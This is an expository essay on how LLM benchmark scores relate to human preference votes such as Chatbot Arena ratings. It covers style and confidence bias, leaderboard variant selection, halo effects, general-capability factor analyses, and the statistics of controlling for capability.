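Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with rated quality, but good answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't establish that a confident tone earns higher ratings. The hidden instructions give better evidence, and answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest ratings. However, that instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which would have lowered the ratings regardless of tone. The result for factual errors is more convincing because it excludes refusals.

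Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, reached a similar conclusion using deliberately flawed answers. Their judges, who included crowd workers, experts and language models, rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The models in these experiments are now obsolete, but it still takes people more effort to check a fact than to notice a confident tone.

### Copying ChatGPT's manner

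If votes have causes of their own, it should be possible to make people like a model more without improving its benchmark scores. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) seemed to do this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained small open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers that ChatGPT had given to the public. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which model had written which answer.

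The crowd workers judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the training didn't improve the models' scores on tests of academic knowledge, factual questions or programming. On Natural Questions, one of the factual tests, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. With imitation training, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation compared two machine-learning methods in a neat, confident list that was completely wrong.

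Some of the improvement was substantive, though. The original models often failed to follow instructions, and after training they stayed on task. That made their answers more useful, so the crowd workers may have been rewarding a real skill that the benchmarks didn't measure. The researchers had also removed programming requests, which the crowd workers couldn't judge reliably but which might have revealed the imitation models' weaknesses.

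More training on ChatGPT's answers soon stopped raising the ratings, whereas starting from a larger, more capable model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores. Because style also raised the ratings without raising the benchmark scores, the experiment supports both views.

Later research found a similar gap when language models did the judging. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared many methods for training models on preferences and reported that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

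### Tuning a model for Arena

When votes affect a model's reputation, developers have a reason to pursue them directly. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in Arena. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. Arena tightened its rules and promised to add the version Meta had released to the public. The experimental version was also among the models that fell when Arena adjusted its ratings for tone and emojis. That is consistent with Meta having won votes partly through style, although a change in rank can't establish what Meta trained the model to do.

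Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices encouraged such tuning. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena let developers test several variants privately and publish only the one they chose. The team examined data from 2 million votes and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the release of Llama 4.

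Choosing the best variant raises a developer's published rating for two reasons. The first is luck. Even identical models get slightly different ratings from different voters, so the highest of several ratings is usually too high. With 3,000 votes at roughly even odds, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. The second reason is that people may really like some variants more than others, and that advantage would last however many people vote.

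When Singh and colleagues tested their own models, two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Judging by the published margins of error, the 17-point gap between the copies is about what chance would produce, but the 38-point gap between the two versions is harder to attribute to chance.

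In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the estimate above, and noted that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had reported much larger simulated gains, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that the size of these gains depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. It also maintained that all developers could test privately. Arena has since begun labeling models it tested before release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

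LMArena seems to be right about luck. The disagreement about real differences between variants is harder to resolve because it concerns what the ratings are for. LMArena argued that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That is reasonable if "better" means that people prefer it. But the most popular of 27 variants may be the most charming rather than the most capable, and readers who take its rating as a measure of capability would then be misled.

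Private testing also gives developers more of Arena's questions to train on. To find out how much this could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent.

| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
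|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to about 200 rating points under the Bradley–Terry formula, but scores on MMLU, which measures knowledge of academic subjects, did not improve. This result repeats the main finding about imitating ChatGPT in a more tightly controlled comparison, because all three models had the same amount of further training.

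LMArena replied that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the experiment can't establish how much a model would gain on Arena itself. The gain there could be much smaller if human voters prefer the trained model's answers less often than GPT-4o does. MMLU also tests only part of what a model can do. Training on users' requests may make a model better at handling them, which is a real improvement even if its knowledge of law or chemistry stays the same. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a rise in preference scores as evidence that general capability has risen.

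### The halo effect in ratings

People who like an answer may give it high marks for everything, including qualities it lacks. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to Thorndike's 1920 work and quotes a common definition: "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes".

Hosking and colleagues found something similar while checking that their crowd workers were paying attention. They showed some answers next to the wrong request, which made the answers irrelevant but no less true. Although the instructions told the workers to judge facts independently of the request, they reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in these answers. The researchers suspected that the workers had formed a bad first impression and then assumed the answers had other faults.

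The halo effect can produce a general factor in ratings even when the underlying qualities are unrelated. Suppose people rate answers on five unrelated qualities, and each rating has a correlation of 0.7 with how much the person likes the answer overall. If the ratings share nothing but this liking, any two of them will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The first principal component will then account for (1 + 4 × 0.49) / 5, or 59% of the variance. A researcher might call this component "general quality", although it would come only from how much the raters liked the answers overall.

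For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators rate answers for helpfulness and four other qualities, with at least three people rating each answer. The earlier *HelpSteer* (2023) used the same five scales but only one annotator per answer.

| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
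|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 need not contradict the finding that factual errors hardly lower people's ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became decisive because nearly all the answers were now coherent. But in HelpSteer2 the same people rated both qualities, whereas Hosking and colleagues used separate groups. Someone who overlooks an error will rate the answer as both correct and helpful, so the two ratings will agree even though both are wrong.

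The agreement figures suggest that this happened to some extent. Agreement between annotators was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, which gives the average of three ratings a reliability of about 0.92. If people's mistakes about correctness were unrelated to their mistakes about helpfulness, we would expect the two averages to correlate at no more than 0.92, even if the two qualities were identical. The actual correlation is slightly higher, so the annotators probably made some of the same mistakes on both scales. We can't tell from the figures whether liking an answer led annotators to think it was correct, or the reverse.

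As the low correlation for verbosity shows, HelpSteer2's annotators, who had detailed guidelines, hardly favoured long answers. In Arena votes, by contrast, length was the strongest influence among the features that LMSYS measured. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because LMSYS compared answers to the same request. But they suggest that the preference for long answers depends partly on who is judging and what instructions they have.

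LLM judges may have a stronger halo effect than people. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), ratings of summaries for coherence and for consistency with the original text correlated at 0.32 when people gave them and at 0.98 when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 gave all its scores in one reply, and changing their order changed the results, so its earlier scores were influencing its later ones.

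Capable models make fewer false statements, which already complicates validating a benchmark of honesty. A second problem arises if people rate a model's honesty partly by how much they like its answers. The honesty ratings will then correlate with anything else that makes answers likeable, including capability, so asking people about honesty separately from overall preference won't necessarily measure it separately.

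### Capability can still be the larger cause

Votes clearly reward some things besides competence. That alone does not make capability a minor influence, or explain why benchmark scores and votes agree.

In the earlier example, the benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on capability and the preference rating has a loading of 0.8. If the rating also has a loading of 0.4 on style, and style is unrelated to capability and to the benchmark, then capability accounts for 64% of the variance in ratings (0.8²) and style for 16% (0.4²). Under these assumptions, the benchmark and the rating still correlate at 0.72, entirely because both reflect capability. Style explains some of the disagreement between them, so removing its influence from the ratings would raise the correlation to about 0.79.

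Style can contribute to the agreement if it raises benchmark scores as well as preference ratings. This is plausible for benchmarks that use LLM judges, since GPT-4 and the crowd workers both rated the imitations of ChatGPT highly. It is much less likely for a multiple-choice exam, where layout and tone don't affect the score.

An analysis of Arena data by Liu (2026) gives some idea of how much style matters. Liu tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 votes using only 11 features of the answers' style, such as word count, bold text and hedging. Given one winning and one losing answer at random, the predictions ranked the winner higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By a standard measure of fit, these features explained only about 4% of the variation in outcomes. The remaining 96% includes differences in taste and chance as well as quality.

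When one model was much stronger than the other, style and the models' overall win rates predicted the winner about equally well, each scoring about 73%. When the win rates were within five percentage points of each other, style scored 58.5% and win rates 53%. Liu concluded that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu selected the close contests by choosing models with similar win rates, so win rates could hardly have predicted which model would win. Two models with equal win rates can also differ in capability if one makes up for weaker answers with better presentation. Between equally capable models, one may give the longer answer to a particular question because its answer covers more. To find out how much capability matters in close contests, researchers need a measure of it that doesn't come from the votes.

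## The view that the common factor comes from which models are compared

Different benchmarks could rank models similarly even if models had no general ability. Researchers usually compare models from several years and of very different sizes. The newest and largest do better at nearly everything, perhaps only because developers have worked on nearly everything. On this view, the common factor depends on which models are compared, and a different set could give a weaker factor or none. The same argument applies to preference ratings, because people also tend to prefer newer and larger models.

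### One ability, or many that developers improve together

Epoch AI describes a "deep" world in which one ability determines how well a model does on every task, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things.

The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, and this was enough to overtake specialised programs at many language tasks.

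Epoch AI's second component, "Claudiness", is modest evidence for the contingent world. Claude models scored highest on it, and the five lowest-scoring models were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The calculation makes the second component uncorrelated with the first, so Claudiness isn't just another measure of overall capability. Epoch AI interprets the pattern as a result of Anthropic concentrating on models that write code and carry out long tasks, without those models also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the deep world, that focus should have made them exceptional at mathematics too. But the statistical evidence for the component was borderline, and the component describes Claude models from 2024 and 2025.

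Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if one ability determined performance on every task. Epoch AI considers this potentially stronger evidence, though training on one industry's tasks may also improve performance on others. A better test would be a benchmark of some unusual skill, with questions that had not leaked into training data. If its scores still followed general capability, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for those models.

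### How a shared trend creates a correlation

Suppose that passing law exams and comforting people are unrelated skills, but that developers improve both every year. For each model,

law = trend + something unrelated

comfort = trend + something else unrelated

The trend is the level typical of models released at that time, and each unrelated part has a variance of 1. If the trend has variance V, the two skills have a covariance of V, because they share nothing else, and each has a total variance of V + 1. Therefore

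correlation = V / (V + 1)

Across models from many years, V might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among models from a single season, V might be only 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.2. With ten such skills, the first principal component would account for 82% of the variance across all the models but only 28% within the season. A researcher studying the first set of models would report a strong general factor, and one studying the second would report a weak one, although the skills are the same.

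This weakening is an example of range restriction. When models differ little in whatever their scores have in common, the unrelated parts of those scores account for more of the differences between the models.

Range restriction also lowers correlations when the shared quantity is a real ability. In the earlier example, the benchmark and the preference rating had loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on capability and correlated at 0.72. Among models whose capability has a quarter of the original variance, they would correlate at only about 0.40, even though capability is still the only link. We would therefore expect a lower correlation among similar models, such as the drop that Gutierrez and colleagues found for BenchAlign among large models, whether the models share an ability or only a trend.

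Published correlations depend on the range of models. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many years tend to correlate more strongly with one another. Time Horizons, a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long a task models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks could more easily rank its models differently. Epoch AI also says the long time span helps explain some of the high correlations for Time Horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ.

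The choice of models can even obscure what the benchmarks test. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* describes an attempt to group the benchmarks in Epoch AI's data by content, but the method grouped them by release date because that date largely determined which models had results on each benchmark.

Comparing few models makes this worse. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models, because correlations from smaller sets vary substantially with the models chosen. Even with fifteen models, the rank correlation between two unrelated measures has a standard error of about 0.27.

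### What remains after removing the trend over time

If the common factor were only a trend over time, it should disappear once researchers control for release date. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had results on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

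Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% of the variance in scores (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond). The first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. The typical correlation between two benchmarks, estimated with the formula for equal correlations, fell from about 0.88 to 0.71.

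Most of the common factor therefore remained, which counts against its being only a trend over time. But this adjustment removes only what models of the same date have in common. Developers release large and small models in the same month, and the small ones will usually score below the line on all five tests. The remaining 77% could still reflect differences in size or budget.

Krakauer's title refers to a second analysis, which compared the first component in different periods using four of the benchmarks.

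| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance due to first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the common factor was strongest when every laboratory followed the same approach of training larger models on more data. It weakened as laboratories began to specialise, particularly in models that reason at length before answering.

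The figures are weak evidence for this history. Krakauer's simulations imply that random scores for seven models on four tests would give a first component of at least 64% about one time in twenty. Random scores for four models would reach that level more often, so the last row is very weak evidence. Krakauer acknowledges that four models can't confirm a second factor in that period, and parallel analysis did not support a second factor in any of the other samples.

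The fall from 92% to 80% is based on eight models in the earlier period and seven in the later one. Krakauer argues that the fall must reflect real specialisation, because models released within six months of one another share almost no trend. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, and scores on MATH were rising by about 34 percentage points a year. That period also included Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. Range restriction alone could make the first component smaller in the later, shorter period. When Krakauer added models one by one without dropping earlier ones, the first component stayed above 90%.

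Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark data and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and all ten averaged −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as evidence of trade-offs between skills. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five tests have equal weights in the first component, as they nearly did here, each model's five remainders must add up to zero, so a model that does better than expected on one test must do worse than expected on at least one other. If the remainders have the same variance on every test, their correlations must average −0.25, even in random data.

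MATH and GPQA Diamond, which test hard reasoning, still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval, which test more routine problem-solving, at 0.53. Hard reasoning and routine problem-solving may therefore be partly separate skills, though 19 models are too few to be confident of this.

### Separating model size from capability

Kearns examined model size instead of release date. The data covered 4,395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of openly available models. Each model had scores on 19 kinds of puzzle from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between two kinds of puzzle was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters. Size accounts for some of the agreement, but among models of the same size, those that do well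 on one kind of puzzle still tend to do well on others.

Ordinary factor analysis gave a dominant factor that made up 72% of the variance the factors explained. Size accounted for 47% of the differences between language models on this factor. Kearns's own statistical model lets size influence each capability. It also relates capabilities to scores by an S-shaped curve, which allows for lucky guesses and for scores that level off near 100%. In this model, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, so none was dominant.

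The S-shaped curve, rather than the allowance for size, broke up the dominant factor. When Kearns used the curve without any information about size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the general factor was not simply a reflection of size. Kearns's model also lets the separate capabilities correlate with one another, and the three largest all rise with size, so a general factor could still underlie them.

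The fit statistics don't settle the matter either. The version without size fitted slightly better on a standard index (0.984 against 0.978, where 1 is perfect), while the version with size did better on measures that penalise complexity. But the version with size needed only five extra parameters, so its advantage on those measures mainly confirms that size helps predict scores, which few people dispute. Kearns also tested how well the capability estimates predicted scores on a kind of puzzle left out of the analysis. Their average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for estimates from principal components, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.64).

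Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the same leaderboard and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks and compared six possible structures. Their measures of success included RMSEA, a standard index of misfit for which lower is better, and how well each structure predicted answers left out of the fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

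| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of left-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors, one for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Related benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus related benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

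The researchers preferred a bifactor model, which has a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, because it fit the data well and made good predictions. They then estimated how each factor changes with model size, adjusting for how developers had trained the models and who had submitted them. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units, or roughly one standard deviation, and the estimate was very stable (0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1).

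Most benchmark-specific factors hardly changed with model size, though the one for MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge, did. The factor for following precise instructions had a slope of −0.08 for size, but it was 1.82 units higher in models with a chat format, a sign of instruction tuning. People who vote on chatbots presumably care about instruction following, so a developer might please them by improving it without making the model larger.

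Kearns and Hardy et al. both found a dimension that rises with model size, using much the same data. They disagree mainly about whether to treat it as an ability. Kearns calls the general factor illusory, whereas Hardy et al. call it real and stable. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation of 0.48 remained after Kearns adjusted for it. Better training data and more training can improve a model without adding parameters.

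Many of the 4,000 entries in Hardy and colleagues' data are modified or merged versions of a few base models, so they provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent models would. Differences between submitters accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than model architecture and type of training combined. The researchers also note that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in human data, though nobody has established whether they do so for language models.

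Across the whole leaderboard, the published ranking and the researchers' ranking by general factor had a rank correlation of 0.86. Yet only one model in the published top 1% was also in the top 1% by general factor. Two measures can therefore agree well across thousands of models and still disagree about which few are best, and buyers are often choosing among those few.

### General factors without a general ability

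Psychologists had this argument about human test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman attributed the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, to a single general intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that scores would also correlate if the tests drew on overlapping sets of small, unrelated abilities.

Thomson's idea, known as sampling theory, has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the mind contains a very large number of independent elements, all equally variable, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the elements it uses. If one test uses a random share p₁ of the elements and another uses p₂, they have a share p₁ × p₂ in common. The correlation between them is the common share divided by the square root of the product of the two shares:

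correlation = (p₁ × p₂) / √(p₁ × p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂

Two tests that each use 80% of the elements will correlate at 0.8. More generally, tests that use proportions p₁ and p₂ of the elements will correlate at √p₁ × √p₂, just as they would if they had loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ on a single general factor. A one-factor model would therefore fit perfectly, although the theory contains no general ability.

Something similar could happen with language models. A law exam and a request for travel advice both require a model to understand the question, recall facts and write a clear answer. Krakauer adds that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, which could also make their scores correlate. We could still define a model's general capability as the number of elements it has acquired, but that would be a total of many abilities and not a cause of them.

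Another explanation, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how van der Maas and colleagues adapted equations that ecologists use for species that benefit from one another. Each ability x grows towards its own limit K, with help from the others:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

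Here, aᵢ is the ability's rate of growth and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the help from the other abilities. With only two abilities that help each other equally, by an amount m, the final levels are

x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂

x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

If the limits K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, these equations give a correlation of 2m / (1 + m²) between the final abilities. For m = 0.5, that is 0.8 again. A trend over time, overlapping elements and mutual help can all produce the same correlation, so we can't tell from the correlation which of them was responsible.

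Evidence suggests that mutualism occurs in people. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model explained these changes better than a model based on a single general factor. The study could compare the two theories because it followed the same people over time, whereas a table of benchmark scores usually contains each model only once.

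If mutualism is right and abilities help each other, a developer who trains a model to program might also make it better at explaining things. In Epoch AI's contingent world, the developer would have to pay for each improvement separately.

### Different test-takers and different benchmarks

A single scale no longer fits the scores when people are among the test-takers. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) added scores for nine groups of people to the kind of data behind Epoch AI's index. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 95%, while skilled people without specialist training scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. But the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, are easy for most people and hard for many models. A single ranking can't place models above people on the science questions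 and below them on the puzzles.

The researchers replaced the single scale with four skills, which predicted left-out scores much better. But their table of scores was only 6% full, and they had to add assumptions to get the same answer from most runs of the calculation. One of the four skills, "Legacy QA", consists mainly of older question-answering tests that nobody has run on recent leading models. The researchers call humans' lead on that skill "more of a data artifact".

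*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with how people ranked chat models' answers in Basque. People's rankings had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the average score on Basque benchmarks. The correlation with English benchmarks was positive but not statistically significant, and the correlation with Spanish ones was about zero on average. Some English and Spanish benchmarks had strongly negative correlations, which the researchers attribute to a trade-off between Basque and other languages. The models that people liked best had often lost some ability in another language, so a researcher who had only these models might never have proposed a general factor.

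Arena ratings can also disagree with a prominent benchmark in English. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) plotted models' Arena ratings against their scores on ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily have higher Arena ratings, and the researchers concluded that scores on such intelligence tests are weak evidence of what people prefer.

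The comparison suggests that some benchmarks agree with votes better than others. But it is weaker evidence than the conclusion implies, because a strong correlation can have exceptions. In the invented table of six models, every model was out of place by one rank, and the rank correlation was still 0.83. ARC-AGI-2 was also so difficult in 2025 that most models solved very few of its puzzles. When nearly all scores are close to zero, small differences between them are mostly noise, which lowers the correlation with any other measure.

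### A shared trend is still a common cause

Suppose the sceptics are right and models have no general ability, only many separate skills that improve together. Law exams and comforting people would then correlate at 0.8 because developers had been improving both. The diagram for a benchmark and a preference rating would be

benchmark score ← general progress → preference rating

This has the same form as the diagram with general capability in the middle, so a developer who defends an honesty benchmark by its correlation with people's ratings has the same problem either way. Rejecting a single underlying ability doesn't make the correlation better evidence that a benchmark measures what people value.

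The two explanations are also hard to separate in practice. Zhu's estimate of capability correlated at 0.88 with release date, so holding one constant removes much of the variation in the other. Release date is a proxy for the computing power, data and training methods available at the time, which could improve one general ability or many separate ones.

Dhar and colleagues suggest that evaluators can measure how well a model performs across a wide range of tasks without assuming an underlying intelligence. That may be enough for someone choosing between an old model and a new one, because the newer model is probably better at most things, whatever the reason.

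The reason benchmark scores and preference ratings agree matters more for how long the agreement will last. If one ability drives both, a benchmark should keep predicting preferences as long as it measures that ability and people still value it. If developers are instead improving separate skills in parallel, the correlation depends on their priorities and could weaken once some concentrate on mathematics and others on conversation.

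## What each view predicts and how to test it

All three views predict that benchmark scores and preference ratings will correlate across a wide range of models, so another such correlation does little to decide between them. Their predictions differ when researchers hold capability constant, compare only similar models, follow a model across versions, or train a model in one respect only.

| Test | One general capability | Preference has causes of its own | Separate skills that improve together |
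|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, holding capability constant | About zero | About zero for exams with an answer key; positive if a benchmark's judges like the same style as voters | About zero for most benchmarks; positive for skills that matter to voters |
| Correlation among models of similar age and size | Lower, but only as much as their narrower range of capability implies | Low, because style decides more of the votes | Near zero for most benchmarks |
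| Changes between versions | Scores and ratings rise and fall together | Either can change without the other | Ratings follow a benchmark only if its skill matters to voters |
| Training that alters only skill or only style | Skill training raises both, even on unrelated requests; style training raises neither | Style training raises ratings but not exam scores | Skill training raises ratings only on requests that need the skill |

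Each view is described here in its pure form, and the truth is probably a mixture. If votes depend mostly on capability and somewhat on style, the size of each effect matters more than whether it is exactly zero. The partial correlation also can't distinguish one general ability from many skills that improve together.

### Holding capability constant

For this test, researchers need three numbers for each model: its score on the benchmark, its preference rating, and an estimate of its general capability from other benchmarks. They calculate the three correlations between these numbers and put them into the partial correlation formula.

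*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* provides a real example, although it compares automated tests of persuasion with one another, not benchmarks with votes. The researchers ran nine tests on the same fifteen models and estimated capability from a knowledge exam and a test of following instructions. In one persuasion test, models tried to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. In another, they tried to change a language model's opinion on a debatable claim. The rankings from these two tests correlated at 0.56. Capability alone would explain this agreement, even if the tests didn't both measure persuasiveness, because the rankings correlated with capability at 0.63 and 0.90, and 0.63 × 0.90 is 0.57. The partial correlation, controlling for capability, was −0.01.

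Controlling for capability can also reveal agreement. A test in which models argued for false claims correlated with the meat test at −0.11, but at 0.39 after controlling for capability. More capable models more often declined to argue for a falsehood, which lowered their scores on that test. Controlling for capability reduced the average agreement between tests from 0.25 to 0.15. This drop was larger than the researchers usually found when they replaced capability with each of 2,000 random orderings of the models. Still, with fifteen models, a partial correlation of −0.01 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

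The estimate of capability should leave out the benchmark under test and similar benchmarks, such as an older version that shares some questions. Otherwise the benchmark's own quirks become part of "general capability", and the formula subtracts some of the link researchers are looking for. In the earlier example with an observed correlation of 0.85, the correct partial correlation is 0.50. Estimating capability by averaging three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, including the one under test, would give 0.42. Averaging three other benchmarks with the same loadings would give 0.57, which is too high because three benchmarks measure capability imperfectly.

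### An imperfect estimate leaves a false link

Suppose again that the benchmark and the preference rating have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on capability and that nothing else links them. Their correlation is 0.72. If the researchers' estimate correlates with true capability at q, the benchmark correlates with the estimate at 0.9q and the rating at 0.8q. The formula then subtracts 0.72q² instead of 0.72:

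partial correlation = 0.72(1 − q²) / √((1 − 0.81q²)(1 − 0.64q²))

For q = 0.9, this gives the false link of 0.34 from the earlier example. Better estimates leave smaller ones:

| Correlation of the estimate with true capability | False partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.49 |

Averaging more benchmarks reduces the false partial correlation. An average of two benchmarks with loadings of 0.87 correlates at 0.93 with the factor they share and leaves a false partial correlation of 0.27, while an average of ten correlates at 0.98 and leaves 0.08. These figures may be too optimistic because they concern only what the chosen benchmarks have in common. If voters respond to a somewhat different ability, such as competence in their own language, even a hundred English-language benchmarks won't measure it well.

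The same problem occurs throughout the social sciences. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. When the simulation was repeated 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings still left a false link in 92% of cases.

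Larger samples make this mistake more likely, because more data makes it possible to detect smaller links, including false ones. If researchers know q, they can divide both correlations that involve the estimate by q, which restores the loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and gives the correct answer of zero. Usually they don't know q exactly, so Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the hidden quantity and the errors in its measures together. A simpler precaution is to repeat the calculation with several plausible values of q and check whether the link remains.

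### How many models the test needs

Too few models cause the opposite problem, because researchers can easily miss a link that exists. The usual calculation first converts the partial correlation r that they hope to detect:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

number of models = 4 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the link if it exists. For r = 0.3, z is 0.3095 and the required sample is about 86 models. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 takes only about 30 models, but detecting one of 0.2 takes about 195. Zhu compared capability with Arena rank for 69 models. With that many, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it were at least 0.33.

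The calculation assumes that models are independent, but several versions from one developer provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. It also assumes that the capability estimate has no error. With 86 models and an estimate that correlates at 0.9 with true capability, researchers would find a statistically significant link about nine times in ten in the example above, even though none exists. They therefore need both a large sample and a very good estimate.

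Correlations from small samples can also disappear. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score among the first nine models, but 0.16 among twenty. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the nine-model correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.97, so it would not have shown the researchers that the correlation could fall so far. Such intervals assume a random sample, and the first models that researchers test are rarely chosen at random.

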